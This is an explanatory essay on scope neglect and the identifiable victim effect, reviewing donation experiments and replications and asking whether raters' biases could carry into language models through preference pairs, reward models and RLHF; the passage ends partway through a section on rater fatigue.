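# Human raters' emotional intuitions and scope neglect in AI post-training

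## What is scope neglect, and how could human ratings bring it back?

Scope neglect, or scope insensitivity, is the tendency to value help almost the same however many people or animals it reaches. Companies shape their language models partly by asking people to compare pairs of answers, then training the model to give the kind they prefer. If those people overlook numbers when they judge an answer about, say, where to send a donation, the model could learn to do the same.

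The best-known demonstration of scope neglect is a 1991 survey of shoppers at two malls in Georgia, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). The shoppers read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that a federal rule could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. Consumers would bear the cost through higher prices. Each shopper then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay per year. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively, and the median was $25 in every group.

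When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, the average payment rose by 10%. The payment per bird fell from 4 cents to less than 0.05 cents. The three sets of answers did not differ reliably in two statistical tests.

Some details of the survey affect how much it can prove. Each shopper saw only one of the three numbers, along with its rough share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl (from "much less than 1 percent" to "about 2 percent"), so the neglect shows only when the groups are compared. The researchers also dropped 29% of the answers, including protests, blanks and implausibly large sums. Exxon paid for the work after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected the authorities to use such surveys to put a price on the damage. One of the researchers later wrote that the company had no influence on the topics or methods, but that the team knew its findings might end up in court.

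Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, proposed that the question calls up a picture of one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that the feeling this picture arouses determines how much people will pay. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the number has little effect. They gathered similar results from other surveys. For example, residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one. But Kahneman and colleagues also called the neglect "neither universal nor absolute", since people do respond to numbers that they can see together and easily judge as high or low. Economists still dispute how common the neglect is.

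Scope neglect is different from the identifiable victim effect, which is the tendency to give more to one described person than to a group known only by numbers. If the effect holds, an appeal with the name, face and story of one hungry girl would raise more than an appeal reporting how many thousands of children in her region are hungry.

Warm glow is the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, whatever it achieves. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, built it into an economic model of charity. A purely altruistic donor would care only about the total a cause receives, and could cut a gift by $100 when the government added $100. Andreoni assumed that donors also care that the gift is their own, and so predicted that public money would only partly displace private gifts. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, applied a similar idea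 to surveys. They hypothesized that the sum people state for a public good is what they would pay for moral satisfaction. This would produce scope neglect if saving 2,000 birds gave people as much of that satisfaction as saving 200,000.

Warm glow is only one possible cause of scope neglect. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments whose results mostly did not fit warm glow. They favoured the simpler explanation that people attend to the type of good on offer and give little weight to its quantity.

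Scope neglect concerns how people respond to a number, so researchers test for it by changing the number while keeping the description fixed. To test for the identifiable victim effect, they change the description. Warm glow is a motive that might explain both patterns or neither. A donor who always picks the cause with a photograph, but would give ten times as much to save ten times as many people, shows the identifiable victim effect without scope neglect.

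### How human choices shape a language model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word (more exactly, the next fragment of a word) across a vast body of text. A pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training, answered in two sentences.

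The first of the later stages is fine-tuning on example answers. The developer continues the next-word training using only carefully prepared questions and answers, until the model responds as an assistant.

The next step is to collect preference pairs. A rater (or annotator), a person paid or invited to judge AI answers, sees two answers to one prompt and marks which is better. The rater may use a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a choice of one answer over the other, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook. The label only compares the two answers, so the preferred one may still be poor.

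A computer can grade answers to some prompts, such as arithmetic problems, because they are either right or wrong. A question such as "I have $100 to give, where should it go?" has no answer key, so a developer who wants to train on it has to rely on somebody's judgement. Suppose a rater is choosing between a vivid single-case answer, which tells the story of one sick child and recommends the hospital that treats her, and an aggregate answer, which compares several charities by how many people each one helps and by how much. A rater who picks the single-case answer may be overlooking the numbers, responding to the identified child, or simply finding that answer better written, and the label does not record the reason.

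The developer then uses the preference pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model altered to give any answer a single score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which carries the names of two statisticians who studied paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, and β measures how closely raters' choices follow the scores. The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on β and on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give each answer an even chance. If A leads by one point, the chance that a rater prefers it is 73% when β is 1, over 99% when β is 5, and barely more than half when β is 0.1. Training adjusts the scores to make raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

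We can also use the formula to infer scores from choices, which is how raters' indifference to numbers could get into the reward model. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the story of the sick child when the rival answer describes a charity that would help 200 people. With β at 1, that share implies a lead of about 0.4 points for the story. If the charity would instead help 20,000 people and 60% of raters still prefer the story, the implied lead is still 0.4. A reward model can therefore fit these raters' choices perfectly without giving any weight to the number of people helped.

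Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The language model writes many answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

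### From raters' habits to a model's advice

We can speak of ratings bringing scope neglect *back* because pretraining gave the model some access to reasoning that takes scope into account. Internet text includes fundraising letters about one child, but also research papers on scope neglect and tables that compare health programmes by lives saved per dollar. A pretrained model can write in either style, depending on the preceding text. Later training makes one style more likely than the other when a user asks for advice.

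Lambert similarly describes post-training (everything after pretraining) as drawing out and amplifying behaviour already latent in the pretrained model. He adds that this view fits light training better than the heavy reinforcement learning behind the leading models, because that training can do more than select a style. On either view, a model that can describe a bias may still show it. It might explain the bird study correctly to a psychology student and still, when someone asks where to send $100, write about one child and leave the numbers out.

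In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that human biases likely affect raters' judgements and make it harder for a reward model to learn what people really value. Their main example is length. Raters reward informative answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model may come to reward length itself. Tired or careless raters may strengthen this false signal by assuming that longer answers are better. A reward model could plausibly come to reward vivid detail in the same way, since good answers often include a concrete story.

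Shah and colleagues then list biases that might matter, including risk aversion, short-sightedness and a tendency to favour whatever comes first or last. The list doesn't include scope neglect, though they don't present the list as complete. Their paper therefore supports the general mechanism but offers no evidence about scope neglect in particular. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on using AI to help people check AI, gives a related warning that unreliable feedback can reward answers that only look good.

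The specific hypothesis, that raters' emotional intuitions restore scope neglect in a trained model, is a chain of five links:

1. Raters have the bias. The people who judge AI answers respond to one described victim and hardly at all to how many victims there are.
2. The bias affects their choice between answers. It has to survive a task in which two texts sit side by side, under written instructions, and in which raters are judging prose and spending none of their own money.
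3. The reward model learns it, by scoring vivid single-case answers above aggregate ones of equal or better quality, or by giving the number of people helped too little weight.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens it, so that a small lead in the scores becomes a large difference in what the model writes.
5. It appears when the model advises or allocates, for instance when a user asks which charity to support or when an organisation has the model divide a budget.

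The conclusion is weaker if any link fails, but some failures matter more than others. If raters weigh numbers sensibly when they compare answers, there is no bias for the remaining links to pass on. But if reinforcement learning passes the bias on without strengthening it, a trained model could still show it about as strongly as the ratings do. Even if each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five hold.

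Evidence for the fifth link alone would not establish the hypothesis either, because a model that favours the single victim may have learned to do so from fundraising letters in its pretraining text rather than from raters. Many developers also now have an AI judge label some of the pairs, in some cases by applying written principles, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. He also observes that biases in preference data pass easily to the finished model, but his examples are flattery, wordiness, formatting habits and undue weight on an answer's opening words, not indifference to numbers. Raters could pass on that indifference only if their own judgements show it.

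## Do the people who rate AI answers share these biases?

Most of the evidence comes from people who had just earned a few dollars, or imagined that they had, and could give some of the money away. None of the researchers below recruited people because they rate AI answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about raters. Small experiments published between 2003 and 2014 found strong effects, but larger ones since then have mostly failed to find a preference for a single described victim.

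### One hungry girl against millions

The effect of identifying a victim is hard to test on its own, because donors may be responding to what a name or photograph tells them about the person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by giving no details about the victims. In their laboratory game, students who had kept $10 could share it with a student who had lost $10. Those who had already drawn the number of the person they would help gave $3.42 on average, while those who were about to draw it gave $2.12. In a second experiment, people in public places around Pittsburgh could give towards a house for a poor family. They gave $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it would choose later, though neither group learned which family it was.

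The best-known experiments on the effect, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), asked people for real donations. An experimenter paid people on a university campus in Pennsylvania $5 to complete a survey about technology. Each person then received a letter asking for a gift to Save the Children, and an envelope for their donation. One version of the letter showed a little girl and briefly described her. The other gave statistics about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. In the first study, with 121 people, those who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics.

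Half of the 121 participants had first read a short lesson about the effect. It explained that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, and gave the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and received over $700,000. After the lesson, gifts to the girl fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. Small and colleagues worried that the lesson had implied that people give too much to children like Jessica, so in a second study they compared it with a version saying that people react *less* to statistics, and found that the wording made no difference.

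They then tried two less direct ways of making people think. When the letter included both the girl's story and the statistics, people gave $1.43, compared with $2.38 when it included only her story. In the last study, some people first did calculations, such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down what they felt on hearing words like "baby". The people who did calculations gave less to the girl than those who wrote about their feelings, but both groups gave about the same when shown the statistics.

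Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for one victim without creating any for large numbers of victims. If the same holds for raters, careful ones might only lose some of their enthusiasm for the story of the sick child. A lesson that closed the gap in sympathy would remove the preference for the story, but it would not make raters favour the charity that helps more people.

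None of these letters varied the number of victims, so they reveal little about scope neglect.

### One child against two or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied both the number of victims and how fully they were identified. At the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, 247 students read about either one sick child or eight who would die without a drug. The sum to be raised for the drug was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases. Some students read only about the illness, while others also learned ages, names or both, or saw photographs. The researchers cropped the single children's pictures from the group portrait so that the same faces appeared in both.

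Students said they would give 84 shekels (about $17) to a single child when they were given the child's age, name and photograph, and 47 shekels when they were given none of these. For a group of eight children, they said they would give 43 shekels with these details and 44 without them. Identification raises giving for a single victim but not for a group, which is called the singularity effect. Across all levels of identification, the number of children made no significant difference, which Kogut and Ritov called "quantity neglect".

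A second study, with 112 students, suggested that emotion was the cause. Students who read about one identified child rated their distress at 5.3 out of 7, compared with about 4.0 for one unidentified child and 4.4 for a group of eight, whether identified or not. Those who felt more distress offered more money, but those who reported more sympathy did not.

The figures are noisy, though. In the first study, each of the eight conditions had only about 30 people, and a single child identified only by age drew 26 shekels, well below the amount for a child about whom students knew nothing. But the preference for one identified child over eight appeared again with real money, both in that paper and in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005). In the 2005 paper, the preference reversed when students had to choose between the child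 and the group.

In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues asked at what number of people in need the decline begins. They use "compassion fade" to mean that feeling and giving both fall as that number rises, whereas in scope neglect giving stays flat. They showed Swedish students a seven-year-old girl, a nine-year-old boy, or both. Students offered less for the two children together than for either one alone.

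The table gives average gifts to children whom donors could see and knew by name.

| Experiment | People | Money | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov, first study | 247 | Hypothetical, shekels | 83.9 | – | 43.5 |
| Kogut and Ritov, third study | 78 | Real, shekels | 6.4 | – | 3.2 |
| Kogut and Ritov, second paper | 153 | Real, shekels | 10.7 | – | 5.0 |
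| Västfjäll and colleagues, study 1a | 208 | Hypothetical, kronor | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| Västfjäll and colleagues, study 1b | 168 | Real, kronor | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| Västfjäll and colleagues, study 2 | 107 | Real, kronor | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Västfjäll and colleagues, study 3 | 131 | Hypothetical, kronor | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

The differences in the Swedish studies are smaller when people give real money. In study 1b, adding a second child lowered donations by 12%, but this drop is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that donations could not rise.

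In study 2, each student saw one, two and eight children in turn, while electrodes on the face recorded muscle activity. The cheek muscle used in smiling was most active for a single child, and its activity partly predicted donations. Activity in a muscle linked to negative feelings showed no reliable trend. Västfjäll and colleagues therefore attribute compassion fade to a loss of good feeling about helping, which is close to warm glow. Kogut and Ritov had attributed the appeal of the single child to distress.

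Study 3 also included groups of children described as one family and shown in one photograph. Eight siblings drew 32.1 kronor, as much as a single child and far more than eight unrelated children. People may therefore give more when they can picture the victims as one unit. An AI answer about "a family of eight" might affect raters as strongly as one about a sick child.

In a final experiment, students chose between two plans for dealing with a leaking chemical train. Plan A carried equal chances of 60 deaths or 40. Plan B carried equal chances of 150 deaths or none, and about half of the students chose it. In another version, the better outcome of plan B was the death of one named engineer, and the share choosing it dropped to 34%. This result is hard to interpret because the second version also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many students had found attractive, and no version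 had one unnamed death for comparison. More students also chose plan A when the engineer was named, and plan A had fewer expected deaths (50, against 75.5), so a strong reaction to one person need not lead to a worse choice.

### What larger studies found

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was reliable mainly in conditions such as a request for money with a photograph of a poor child who bears little blame for the need.

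Even this estimate may be too high. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* that the three most powerful studies in the pool found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies and found signs that positive results were more likely to be published. Their corrected estimate was .002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

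Maier and colleagues also ran a new version of the charity-letter experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists their attempt as failed. Whether the victim was identified explained none of the variation in gifts, and the margin of error allowed for at most 0.3%.

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the 1,835 who met their criteria. Participants read about one sick child or eight and imagined giving away part of a $5 payment. The average answer was around $3 in every group. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number had a reliable effect. The combination of the two had explained about 6% of the variation in the original study, but it had no reliable effect in this one. Participants'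 distress didn't follow the original pattern either.

Participants did offer less to children described as Russian than to children described as American. The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.24 (the gap between the two averages in units of their standard deviation), but it suggests that a rater's nationality could matter more than the presence of a name and a face.

The replication differed from the original in ways that might have hidden an effect. Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum, whereas Majumder and colleagues set a ceiling of $5, and about 36% of those who read about named American children chose the maximum. The replication's photographs were also slightly distorted. Both studies used imaginary money, so that alone cannot explain the failure to replicate.

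Compassion fade has had a similar history. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) came from researchers at institutions that included Linköping University and Decision Research, where members of the original team worked. It reports an online experiment in which 1,177 Americans read about one child or eight in Darfur, a war zone in Sudan. Participants felt slightly more compassion for the eight children than for the one. When they imagined having $25 to spare, the amounts they offered to one child and to eight did not differ reliably.

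*Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 people, did find that larger groups of victims received less help on average, both in what people intended and in what they did. Donors expected to feel better about helping a smaller group and thought their help would achieve more. However, the pooled average could overstate the effect if studies that found one were more likely to be published, and the two large online experiments found no decline. It is therefore unclear whether giving falls as the number of victims rises, but experiments of this kind in which giving rises nearly in proportion are hard to find.

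### Equal gifts can still mean scope neglect

The failed replications are good news about human judgement as far as the identifiable victim effect is concerned. If people offer $3 whether or not they see a child's face, seeing the face doesn't change how much they give. But if they also offer $3 whether the money would help save one child or eight, that result counts against a preference for the single victim but is also what scope neglect would produce. Majumder and colleagues note that people who respond in proportion to a problem should have given more to the eight.

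The evidence therefore supports only part of the hypothesis about AI training. There is now little reason to expect raters in general to prefer an answer because it names one child, but more reason to suspect that they would score an answer about the same whether the charity in it helps 200 people or 20,000.

Equal gifts do not prove that donors ignored the number of children, though. Someone who always gives $3 of a $5 payment to charity, and sends it wherever it will save the most lives, would give $3 whether the only option was the one child or the eight. Someone who never noticed the number might do the same. We could tell these two donors apart by letting them choose between the causes, but in most of these experiments each participant saw only one cause.

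The reason for flat giving matters for AI because raters give up nothing by preferring the answer that would help more people. Flat giving should therefore not carry over to ratings if it comes from fixed budgets, but it could if it comes from inattention. Imaginary gifts are in this respect a closer match for rating than real ones, since neither a rater nor an imaginary donor spends any money.

Surveys in which people put a price on a public good avoid the $5 ceiling, and their results vary more than the bird study suggests. The economist Richard Carson and his colleagues have long argued that poor surveys cause scope neglect. In two large studies from 1994, they interviewed people in person, used extensive visual aids, and found that people were willing to pay more for a larger amount of the good. Defenders of such surveys hold that people respond to scope if they understand the good, believe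 it could be provided, and answer carefully.

More recent evidence is mixed. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites a review of 59 studies of goods that people value without using them, such as remote wilderness. In 27 of them, payments did not detectably increase with scope. Even the studies that passed this test may not show proportionate valuation, because the test requires only a detectable increase, which can be far out of proportion to the benefit.

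Chung himself found considerable sensitivity to scope. Participants spent nine minutes in a virtual Amazon rainforest or watching a video of it, then stated what they would pay for programmes to protect 20% and 50% of the forest. The scope elasticity, the percentage rise in payment for each 1% rise in the amount protected, was 0.588 for virtual reality and 0.576 for video. At either rate, increasing protection from 20% to 50% of the forest raises the payment by roughly 70%. In the bird survey, the elasticity was about 0.02.

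Chung's participants had two advantages over the shoppers in Georgia: they each valued both programmes, and they could see on a satellite view how much of the forest each programme would cover. Kahneman and colleagues had made an exception for such cases.

But prompting people to think about the number isn't always enough. In "unit asking", a fundraiser first asks donors what they would give to help one person, then what they would give to help the whole group. Maier, Caviola, Schubert and Harris (2023) tried a version in which the group grew over several questions. This raised the final offers by about the same amount however large the group was, so it didn't make donors more sensitive to scope.

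### Who rates AI answers

The early experiments mostly tested students in Pennsylvania, Jerusalem and Sweden. AI companies have used a wider range of people as raters, but publish few details about who rates their latest models.

Some early raters were recruited through MTurk, as were participants in the replications. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AI company Anthropic used American MTurk workers and freelancers from the hiring site Upwork. Psychologists also use MTurk heavily. For instance, *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman) planned a sample of 1,400 MTurk workers for a replication of experiments on biases in charity. The American crowdworkers in Majumder and colleagues' study are therefore a closer match for these raters than the students are. Those crowdworkers showed no preference for the identified child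 and no reliable response to the number of children.

It is less certain that contractors share these biases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI chose them partly because their rankings agreed closely with those of its own researchers, so they were not a random sample of crowdworkers. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis outnumbered Americans.

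Raters' culture could affect whether they share these biases. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, compared Bedouin and Western Israeli participants, who read about either one child or eight children in need of an expensive medicine. People with collectivist values, which stress dependence on others, were more likely to give similar amounts to the single child and to the group. Raters from more collectivist countries might therefore favor a single victim less, but giving similar amounts to one child and to eight doesn't show that they take the number of victims into account.

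Companies also pay specialists such as doctors and programmers to judge answers in their own fields. The closest evidence on these specialists comes from studies of doctors. In a 1990 study by Redelmeier and Tversky, which Kogut and Ritov describe, doctors were more likely to order an extra test when considering one patient than when considering a group of similar patients. Two later studies did not reproduce the finding. None of these studies shows whether a doctor comparing two pieces of written advice would overlook the number of patients helped.

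Ordinary users also supply ratings, by marking an answer as good or bad or by choosing between two. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better reply. A user who has $100 to give is in much the same position as the donors in these experiments, because their own money is at stake and they may have a fixed sum in mind. But most users who vote on an answer about donating may not be planning to donate, and are judging only how good the advice seems.

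## Would the bias survive when two answers are compared side by side?

In most of the experiments on giving, each person saw only one cause. Raters usually see two answers at once, and people take more notice of a number when they can compare it with another. This is the strongest reason to doubt that raters' choices would show scope neglect.

### Why numbers count for more in a comparison

Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which a person judges two or more options together, from separate evaluation, in which a person judges one alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed that preferences can reverse between the two. He asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger dictionary, but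 among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary tended to offer more.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. A second dictionary lets them compare the number of entries.

He then used this idea to predict how students would value two programmers, one with excellent grades who had written 10 programs in a certain language and one with mediocre grades who had written 70. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700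 to the one with better grades. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. That preference also reversed when people saw both sets.

The number of victims in an appeal is similarly hard to judge on its own. Most people agree that it is better to save more birds, but have no idea whether 20,000 is a lot. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes an experiment in which people who saw only one figure offered no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100. When people saw both figures, they offered almost twice as much for 200.

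Kogut and Ritov tested whether people would still prefer to help one identified child when they could compare that child with a group. They paid 185 students 20 shekels for another task, then invited the students to donate towards a drug for one sick child or for a group of seven. Both appeals gave the children's names, ages and photographs, and the total cost of the drug was the same. Some students saw only one appeal. The rest saw both, and some of them could give to either or both while others could give to only one.

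Erlandsson ran ten experiments on helping, with 9,187 participants in total. Two of them, with about 2,000 participants from the online research marketplace Prolific, compared a project that would treat one identified patient with a project that would treat three unidentified patients. The patients were children with cancer in one experiment and adults with COVID-19 in the other, and no real money was involved.

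| Experiment | Measure | One, seen alone | Group, seen alone | One, seen with group | Group, seen with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov | Gift in shekels | 9.50 | 5.60 | 2.45 | 3.04 |
| Erlandsson, cancer | Rating out of 100 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 86.8 |
| Erlandsson, COVID-19 | Rating out of 100 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 49.2 | 76.8 |

When Kogut and Ritov's students could give to both cases, they divided their money fairly evenly, and the group's small lead was not statistically reliable. When they had to choose, gifts to the group averaged 5.29 shekels and gifts to the single child 2.29. In Erlandsson's experiments, only 13% of those who had to choose picked the single patient. In three online experiments with 1,348 people, described in *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021) also found that the usual preference for one person over several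 reversed when people judged the two side by side.

In Kogut and Ritov's experiment, comparing the two cases reduced donations to the single child without increasing donations to the group. Students who saw only the single child gave more than students who saw both cases gave in total. Small and colleagues had found something similar when they taught donors about the identifiable victim effect.

People sometimes choose the option that helps fewer patients even when they compare the two side by side. In Erlandsson's other experiments, 80% of people would rather treat four patients now than six in a year, and 70% would rather treat one relative than three strangers. Nearly half chose a project that would treat all four patients in need over one that would treat six out of 100. His experiments also used small numbers. A person who picks three patients over one can tell which number is larger,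 but may still care no more about 20,000 victims than about 200.

Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) summarises Sunstein's argument that the extra context in a side-by-side comparison does not automatically make people's judgments more meaningful. Still, if raters had to choose between one patient and three, these experiments suggest that most would choose the three.

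### Raters compare answers, not victims

Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost every developer trains on side-by-side comparisons. In these comparisons, a rater sees two answers to one prompt, and both answers usually concern the same need. Suppose a user wants help writing an appeal after a flood in which 4,000 families lost their homes. One draft opens with a grandmother waiting on her roof and the other with the number of families, but both ask for help for the same 4,000 families.

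Hsee argues that comparing options makes an attribute easier to evaluate when the options differ on it. If both drafts mention the 4,000 families, comparing the drafts makes their difference in tone obvious but doesn't help the rater judge whether 4,000 is many. Erlandsson tested a close parallel, in which two projects would each treat three patients but only one project identified them. When forced to choose, 73% of people picked the project with identified patients in the cancer experiment and 65% did in the COVID-19 experiment. When the other project would treat more patients, a large majority chose that one instead.

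Some feedback involves no comparison. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button, or a rater who gives an answer four points out of five, is making a separate evaluation. Lambert says developers mostly keep such scores as extra information, though they can also train a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

People can favor one answer when they score each separately and the other when they compare them side by side. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers from a small early model on a scale of one to seven, and separately collected side-by-side judgments of the same answers. The scores and the judgments disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. This figure overstates the conflict, because people gave many answers the top score, and a pair with equal scores counted as a disagreement whenever the side-by-side judgment named a winner. But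 in one example, which fits Hsee's account, people scored a denser answer higher when they saw it alone and preferred the more accurate answer when they saw the pair.

### One question and four answers

A simple example can separate a bias about numbers from a taste in writing. Suppose a user has $3,000 to give and asks whether to pay for an operation that would save the sight of a girl called Rosa or to support a programme that treats eye infections. For the same money, the programme would treat 1,000 children and save the sight of 20 of them. Both options prevent blindness, so the main difference is how many children keep their sight.

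A model could give any of the four answers below. All include the figures for both options, but they differ in tone and in which option they recommend.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Vivid-one | Fund the operation. Rosa is six, and she holds her picture book an inch from her nose. The programme would save the sight of 20 children, but with your $3,000 Rosa could see her mother smile from across the room. |
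| Plain-one | Fund the operation. It would save one child's sight for $3,000. The programme would save the sight of 20 children for the same sum, but with the operation you would know whom you had helped. |
| Vivid-many | Fund the programme. Picture a row of six-year-olds at school, rubbing eyes too sore to open. The operation would save Rosa's sight, but the same $3,000 would let 20 children go on seeing their mothers smile. |
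| Plain-many | Fund the programme. It would save the sight of 20 children for $3,000. The operation would save one child's sight for the same sum. |

If a rater prefers vivid-one to plain-one, or vivid-many to plain-many, we learn only that they like vivid writing. Both answers in each pair recommend the same thing, so even a rater who always picks the vivid one may still care a great deal about numbers.

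To find a bias about numbers, we have to compare answers that have the same tone but different recommendations. A rater who prefers plain-one to plain-many is choosing one child over 20, even though neither answer describes Rosa's life. If raters instead prefer plain-many to plain-one but vivid-one to vivid-many, the description of Rosa has probably changed their minds, as the identifiable victim effect would predict.

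A researcher could test for scope neglect by showing the two plain answers to several groups of raters, with the programme saving the sight of two, 20 or 200 children depending on the group. If 60% of raters chose the programme in every group, they would be neglecting scope. If 95% chose it in every group, the result would be harder to interpret, because the share could hardly rise. Raters who value 200 children a hundred times as much as two would make the same choices as raters who just pick the larger number. These pairs could therefore teach a reward model that saving more children's sight is better, but not how much better.

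The label is most ambiguous when a rater prefers a vivid answer that recommends helping one person to a plain answer that recommends a programme helping many, because the answers differ in both tone and recommendation. It would help to show the same rater a second pair in which the answer favouring the one person is plain and the answer favouring the programme is vivid. A rater who cares only about tone would now choose the programme. Developers who collect ordinary preference pairs have no reason to run this second comparison, so many of their labels could be ambiguous in the same way.

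### Direct bias and carry-over

Raters could teach a reward model to favour vivid-one in two ways. The first is direct bias, where they give too little weight to numbers when judging answers to questions about aid. The second is carry-over, where they prefer warm, concrete answers in general and the reward model applies that preference to questions about aid.

Carry-over can happen even if every rater judges correctly. Raters may well be right to prefer a warm answer with a concrete example when someone asks about grief or a first job interview. But as Lambert points out, a reward model combines tone, length, taste and everything else that influenced the raters into a single score. If the model learns from thousands of ordinary questions to score warm answers higher, it may also do so when someone asks where to send $3,000.

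The evidence from joint evaluation weakens the case for direct bias much more than the case for carry-over. Seeing two answers together may help a rater notice that 20 children are more than one, but it doesn't help when the prompt is about a job interview and there are no numbers of victims to compare.

Carry-over may also matter more because few prompts concern large numbers of lives. Suppose 100 preference pairs out of 100,000 depend on how many people a decision would help, while 30,000 have one answer that is clearly warmer. Even if raters labelled all 100 perfectly, the reward model would have far more examples to learn from about warmth than about the number of people helped.

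However, a liking for warmth does not by itself favour the single child. A reward model might give 0.8 points for vivid writing and 0.4 points for recommending the programme. Vivid-one would then score 0.8 and plain-many 0.4, so with β at 1 the preference formula would give vivid-one a 60% chance of winning. But vivid-many, which recommends the programme that saves the sight of more children, would score highest of the four, at 1.2.

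Carry-over therefore leads to worse advice only if warm answers tend to be about the single case. They plausibly are, because a moving sentence about Rosa's picture book is easier to write than one about 20 children whose infections never became serious. If a language model seldom writes anything like vivid-many, the reward model will mostly compare a warm answer about Rosa with a dry one about the programme.

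### Time pressure, instructions and fatigue

Raters' working conditions might also affect how much weight they give to numbers. Kogut and Ritov cite research by Hsee and Rottenstreich suggesting that people who rely on feeling notice whether there is a victim but hardly respond to how many there are, while people who rely on calculation respond almost in proportion to the number. If raters in a hurry rely on feeling, they could pay less attention to the 20 children.

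Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, write that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but this remains a conjecture that they did not test. They did test whether raters are consistent, using PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for AI answers. In 683 cases, one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in about 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

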